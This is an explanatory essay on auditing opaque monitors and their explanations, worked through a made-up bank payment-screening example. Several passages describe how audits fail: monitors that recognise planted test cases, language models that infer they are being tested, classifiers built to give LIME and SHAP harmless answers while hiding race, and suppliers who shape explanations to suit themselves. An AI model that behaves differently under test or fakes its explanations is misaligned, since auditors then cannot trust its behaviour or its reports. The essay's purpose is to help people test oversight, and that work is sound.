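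Randomly chosen real payments are a poor test of a monitor because fraud is rare. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the bank investigates 300 randomly chosen payments that the monitor cleared. If it finds no fraud, it can be fairly confident that less than 1 per cent of cleared payments are fraudulent. But the share would be only about 0.1 per cent even if the monitor cleared every fraudulent payment. Old fraud cases are more informative, but most of them are cases that someone caught, so they under-represent the kinds of fraud that go unnoticed. The supplier may also have trained the monitor on them.

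The 1 per cent limit applies only to payments like the planted ones. If 15 of the 300 involve a chain of shell companies, a clean result puts the miss rate for that method below 18 per cent, a much weaker limit. If none of them do, the test doesn't measure the miss rate for that method at all. Realistic cases take a lot of work, because each needs an account with months of believable history, and the bank has to withdraw the flags before anyone reports an invented customer to the police. But planted cases can expose faults that old cases don't. For example, the monitor that relied on a staff code would miss planted payments because they don't contain the code.

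The calculation also assumes that the monitor can't recognise the planted cases. A monitor that could might catch all 300 and miss every real launderer. Slack and colleagues' classifiers similarly treated LIME's and SHAP's queries differently from real cases. Language models can also infer that they may be being tested, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this awareness among the main limitations of testing a finished model. To check for recognisable differences, the bank can train a small classifier to distinguish its planted payments from real ones. If the classifier does better than chance, the bank needs to make the planted payments more realistic. Even if it doesn't, a more capable monitor might still detect a difference that the classifier missed.

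To test whether the monitor is fair to innocent customers, the bank also has to plant ordinary payments and compare how often the monitor flags them for different groups. A monitor could catch every launderer and still flag innocent customers from one group more often than those from another.

### Testing whether the explainer depends on the model

If the bank wants to keep using explanations, it can test the explainer separately. An explainer that describes a model should produce a different explanation when the model changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into two tests for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

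One test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and recomputed the attribution at each stage. The other shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, though it could only guess on new images. An attribution that hardly changes in these tests can't be describing what the original network learned.

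The plain gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer to find the important regions of an image. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its attributions barely changed even when all the weights were random. The attributions looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, but an edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced very similar pictures.

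Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative scores barely resembled the original. Someone judging by eye could have missed the change.

A bank can easily run the first test on LIME or SHAP, since both work with any model it can query. The bank replaces the monitor with a network with random weights and checks whether the explainer still lists speed and a new payee. A text generator that had learned its reasons from old case files would fail, because it would write the same reason whatever the monitor computed. The second test is harder to run because it requires the training data and another round of training.

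An explainer can pass these tests and still mislead, because they detect an explainer that ignores the model but not a supplier who has built the model to produce convenient explanations. For example, the gradient of the loan model built to hide its use of gender consists of the model's weights, so it changes whenever the weights do and would pass.

Failing a sanity check is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task and the data. In its experiments, each image contained two objects, and one network learned to identify the first object while another learned to identify the second. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its attributions looked different from those for a random network, so it passed the modified tests, as the plain gradient did.

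These results are compatible. When a photograph contains only a bird, an explainer that traces outlines will highlight the bird whether or not the network uses it. Adding a second object lets the test distinguish these two cases. For payments, the bank could train one small classifier to use only speed and another to use only the payee, then run the explainer on both for the same payment, one that is fast and goes to a new payee. If the explainer gives the same reasons for both classifiers, it fails the test, which is closer to the bank's own use than a test on photographs.

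### Planting a defect

A more demanding test is whether explanations help people find a fault they don't already suspect. To test this, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built faulty image classifiers for *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. One classifier estimated bone age from hand X-rays. They pasted a hospital tag onto the X-rays of all the children in the training data who had not reached puberty, and the classifier learned to associate the tag with that age group. They planted two other signals the same way, a striped pattern and a blurred background, and also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

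To confirm that a classifier relied on a signal, the researchers added the signal to images the classifier had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the class associated with it. They called a classifier defective if more than 85 per cent of the images moved, and normal if fewer than 10 per cent moved for every signal and class.

When the X-ray contained the tag, attributions for the defective classifier highlighted it fairly well, scoring 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal attribution that highlighted only the tag (1 means identical). But attributions for the normal classifier, which did not use the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the classifier uses it. The attribution methods performed poorly on the blurred background even when the researchers knew to look for it.

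An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may examine only X-rays without one. For these images, the defective and normal classifiers' attributions had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 under three of the four attribution methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions don't reveal the fault in this situation, although on their own scale these scores mean the attributions looked rather different. The difference would be of little use to an auditor who had only the defective classifier, because they would have no normal one to compare it with.

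The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some participants knew about the possible faults. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal classifier, not warned | Defective classifier, not warned | Normal classifier, warned | Defective classifier, warned |
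|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The only participants who rejected the defective classifier were those who had been warned and had also seen concept scores. TCAV measures how much a classifier depends on a concept that the user specifies, so someone has to think of the tag before TCAV can test whether the classifier depends on it.

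The explanations helped a little even when people had not been warned. Those who saw attributions or concept scores rated the defective classifier a point lower than the normal one, while those without explanations rated both the same. A drop from 4 to 3 might make a careful auditor investigate, but it wouldn't stop a bank from buying the monitor.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broader conclusion, arguing that some explanations may help detect unknown faults. It compares explanations from defective and normal models, and proposes a score that works for every type of explainer. A measurable difference between the two sets means that the explanations contain some trace of the fault. A reviewer might not notice that trace, however, and the study with 200 people addresses this more directly.

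A bank could run a similar trial by adding a false signal to its training data, training a throwaway monitor on it, and giving the monitor's explanations to its auditors without warning them. This takes a training run and some of the auditors' time. If they find the fault, the bank has learned that its explanations can reveal an accidental fault of that kind. A fault that a supplier had deliberately hidden would probably be harder to find.

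### Changing a stated reason

The bank can also test a single explanation by changing the facts it cites. Suppose the monitor gives the €9,400 payment a score of 0.90, and the explanation lists speed and a new payee. The bank resubmits the payment, changing one fact at a time. The table gives the scores from three invented monitors that all give this explanation. The threshold for a flag is still 0.80.

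| Change to the payment | Monitor that uses speed and payee | Monitor that uses only birthplace | Monitor that uses all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90, flag | 0.90, flag | 0.90, flag |
| The money waits a week | 0.20, clear | 0.90, flag | 0.20, clear |
| The payee is long established | 0.50, clear | 0.90, flag | 0.50, clear |
| The customer was born in the country | 0.90, flag | 0.10, clear | 0.60, clear |

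Changing the two cited facts exposes the monitor that uses only birthplace, but not the one that uses all three features, because the reasons that monitor gives are true but incomplete. The change in the last row reveals the missing reason, but the bank would think to try it only if it already suspected birthplace.

The test can also make a true reason look false. Suppose a monitor flags any payment that leaves within an hour and any payment to an account on a watch list. If a payment meets both conditions, slowing it down doesn't change the verdict, even though its speed was enough to get it flagged. The bank would have to change both facts together to clear the payment. If a narrative cites ten features, as those at OCBC do, there are 45 pairs to test and 1,023 combinations in all.

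The bank has to change related fields together, such as the amount and the resulting balance, because the builder may have freely chosen how the monitor responds to impossible payments. A language model's verdict may also vary when the payment hasn't changed, so the bank should submit each version several times. As a control, it should also change something that ought not to matter, such as the customer number.

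Each test covers only one payment, but the arithmetic for planted cases applies here too. If the bank changes the birthplace field in 300 randomly chosen flagged payments and no verdict changes, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of flags depend on that field. The starting cases are real, so the bank doesn't have to invent customers. But like Le Merrer and Trédan's pairs, the test can miss a monitor that uses a proxy for birthplace.

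### Proving that the supplier ran the agreed explainer

If a supplier keeps the monitor secret, the bank can't observe whether the same model produced the verdict and the explanation. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, describe a system that lets the supplier prove this without revealing the model. It combines two cryptographic tools:

- A commitment is a short string that the supplier calculates from the model's weights and publishes in advance. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the supplier can't later find different weights that match it.
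- A zero-knowledge proof convinces the bank that the supplier carried out a stated calculation correctly on the committed weights, again without revealing them.

The stated calculation is a version of LIME, with settings that are public or that the supplier has also committed to. To stop a supplier from rerunning LIME until a convenient explanation appears, ExpProof generates LIME's altered copies of the input from two random numbers. The supplier commits to one number before seeing the case, and the person asking for the explanation supplies the other.

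Fitting LIME's linear model inside a cryptographic proof would be slow. The supplier therefore fits the model outside the proof and proves only that the result is close enough to the best possible fit, which takes much less computation.

On a server with 64 processors, each proof for neural networks and standard LIME took at most 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. At that speed, proving the explanations for the roughly 100 cases a week that OCBC's analysts can investigate would take up to two and a half hours. Proving the explanations for all 20,000 or more weekly scores could take 500 hours, about three weeks.

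Such a proof prevents the supplier from explaining one model's verdict with another model, changing LIME's settings for an awkward case, or quietly replacing the monitor after an audit. But it doesn't show that the explanation is faithful. Slack and colleagues' classifiers, which answer LIME's queries with a harmless rule, are single models that a supplier could commit to. LIME would run as agreed and the proof would be valid, but the explanation would still hide the use of race. The bank also needs to choose the settings itself, since a commitment to misleading settings only guarantees that the supplier will use them every time.

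For language models, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that proves a response came from a model the provider has committed to. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. A bank could more easily do this for a sample of disputed verdicts than for every payment. The proof would establish that the committed monitor produced both the verdict and the reason, but the reason could still be made up.

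### Access for outside auditors

Most of these tests need only black-box access, which is the ability to submit cases and read the results. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than this. With access to a model's internals, they can search for failures more efficiently, study how the model works, and retrain it to find out what it can do. The paper also calls for auditors to have information about how the developer built and tested the model.

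Several problems in the payments example support the argument that auditors need more than query access. With the monitor's weights, an auditor could project its gradients onto the data manifold or fit probes to its activations. With the training data, an auditor could search for the staff code in the reference field, which an auditor limited to queries could find only by guessing.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit, and leaves open when an auditor needs more. It points out that query access works for any kind of model and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong if a monitor can recognise tests or a supplier gives auditors different answers from everyone else.

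In autumn 2026, two AI developers announced that they would let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These arrangements cover the developers' own models and safeguards, so they are only a rough guide to what a bank could get from a supplier. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic said it was doing this because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It also wants evaluators to have no equity in the company.

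METR has six people at Anthropic, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The company can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to describe the important gaps. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the assessment, which is still better than relying on the company's own account, as long as METR has no stake in the result.

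OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's part is the most relevant to monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI and will ask, among other things, whether they could detect reasoning related to subversion, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes a preliminary agreement for METR to assess OpenAI's monitoring again.

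The access at OpenAI is narrower than at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December, with access that is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about such models. OpenAI decides on requests for further access, must approve the staff involved, and can ask for redactions. OpenAI's independent safety committee will receive the full report. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues that they fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators employee-level access.

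Apollo and Transluce are both allowed to report how the restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will also list the requests that OpenAI declined. This right is valuable because a report that finds no problems deserves less confidence if the developer withheld the most relevant records. A bank could ask for the same right in its contract with a supplier, with little burden on either side. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the approach may achieve little if evaluators lack adequate access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

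### Monitors simple enough to read

Rudin's alternative to explaining a complicated monitor is to build one that people can read. For instance, a bank could use this points system:

- 3 points if the money left within an hour of arriving
- 2 points if the payee is new
- 1 point if the amount is above €5,000
- Flag at 5 points or more

The €9,400 payment gets 6 points, so the verdict is "flag". The list is the monitor, so the explanation can't differ from the computation. Anyone can read the list and confirm that birthplace has no direct influence on the verdict. Readable rules can also expose a bad model, as they did for most of the law students who saw the bail model's own rules.

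Rudin argues that for tables of meaningful features, simple models often do about as well as complicated ones, contrary to the common assumption that a readable model must be less accurate. One of her examples is a set of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as the commercial COMPAS score. She also argues that when many models fit the data equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

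Building a good readable model takes expertise and computing time, and the result still has weaknesses. A launderer who learned the rules above could evade them by waiting 61 minutes. A rule about the customer's first language could stand in for birthplace, though an auditor would see the rule. A points system with 280 features would be readable in principle but hard to follow in practice.

Rudin's evidence comes mainly from data in tables, which makes her approach hard to apply to language-model monitors. Such a monitor may have to judge a customer's message or hundreds of pages of another AI system's work. It uses billions of weights, few of which have a meaning a person could state, and nobody has found a short list of rules that does the same job.

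A bank could use a language model only to answer narrow questions, such as whether the customer's message mentions buying property, and let a readable points system combine the answers. An auditor could then read the points system's rules and test the model's answers with planted messages. But the model might answer "no" more often when the customer has a foreign name, and the points system would then flag customers because of that bias without any visible sign of it.
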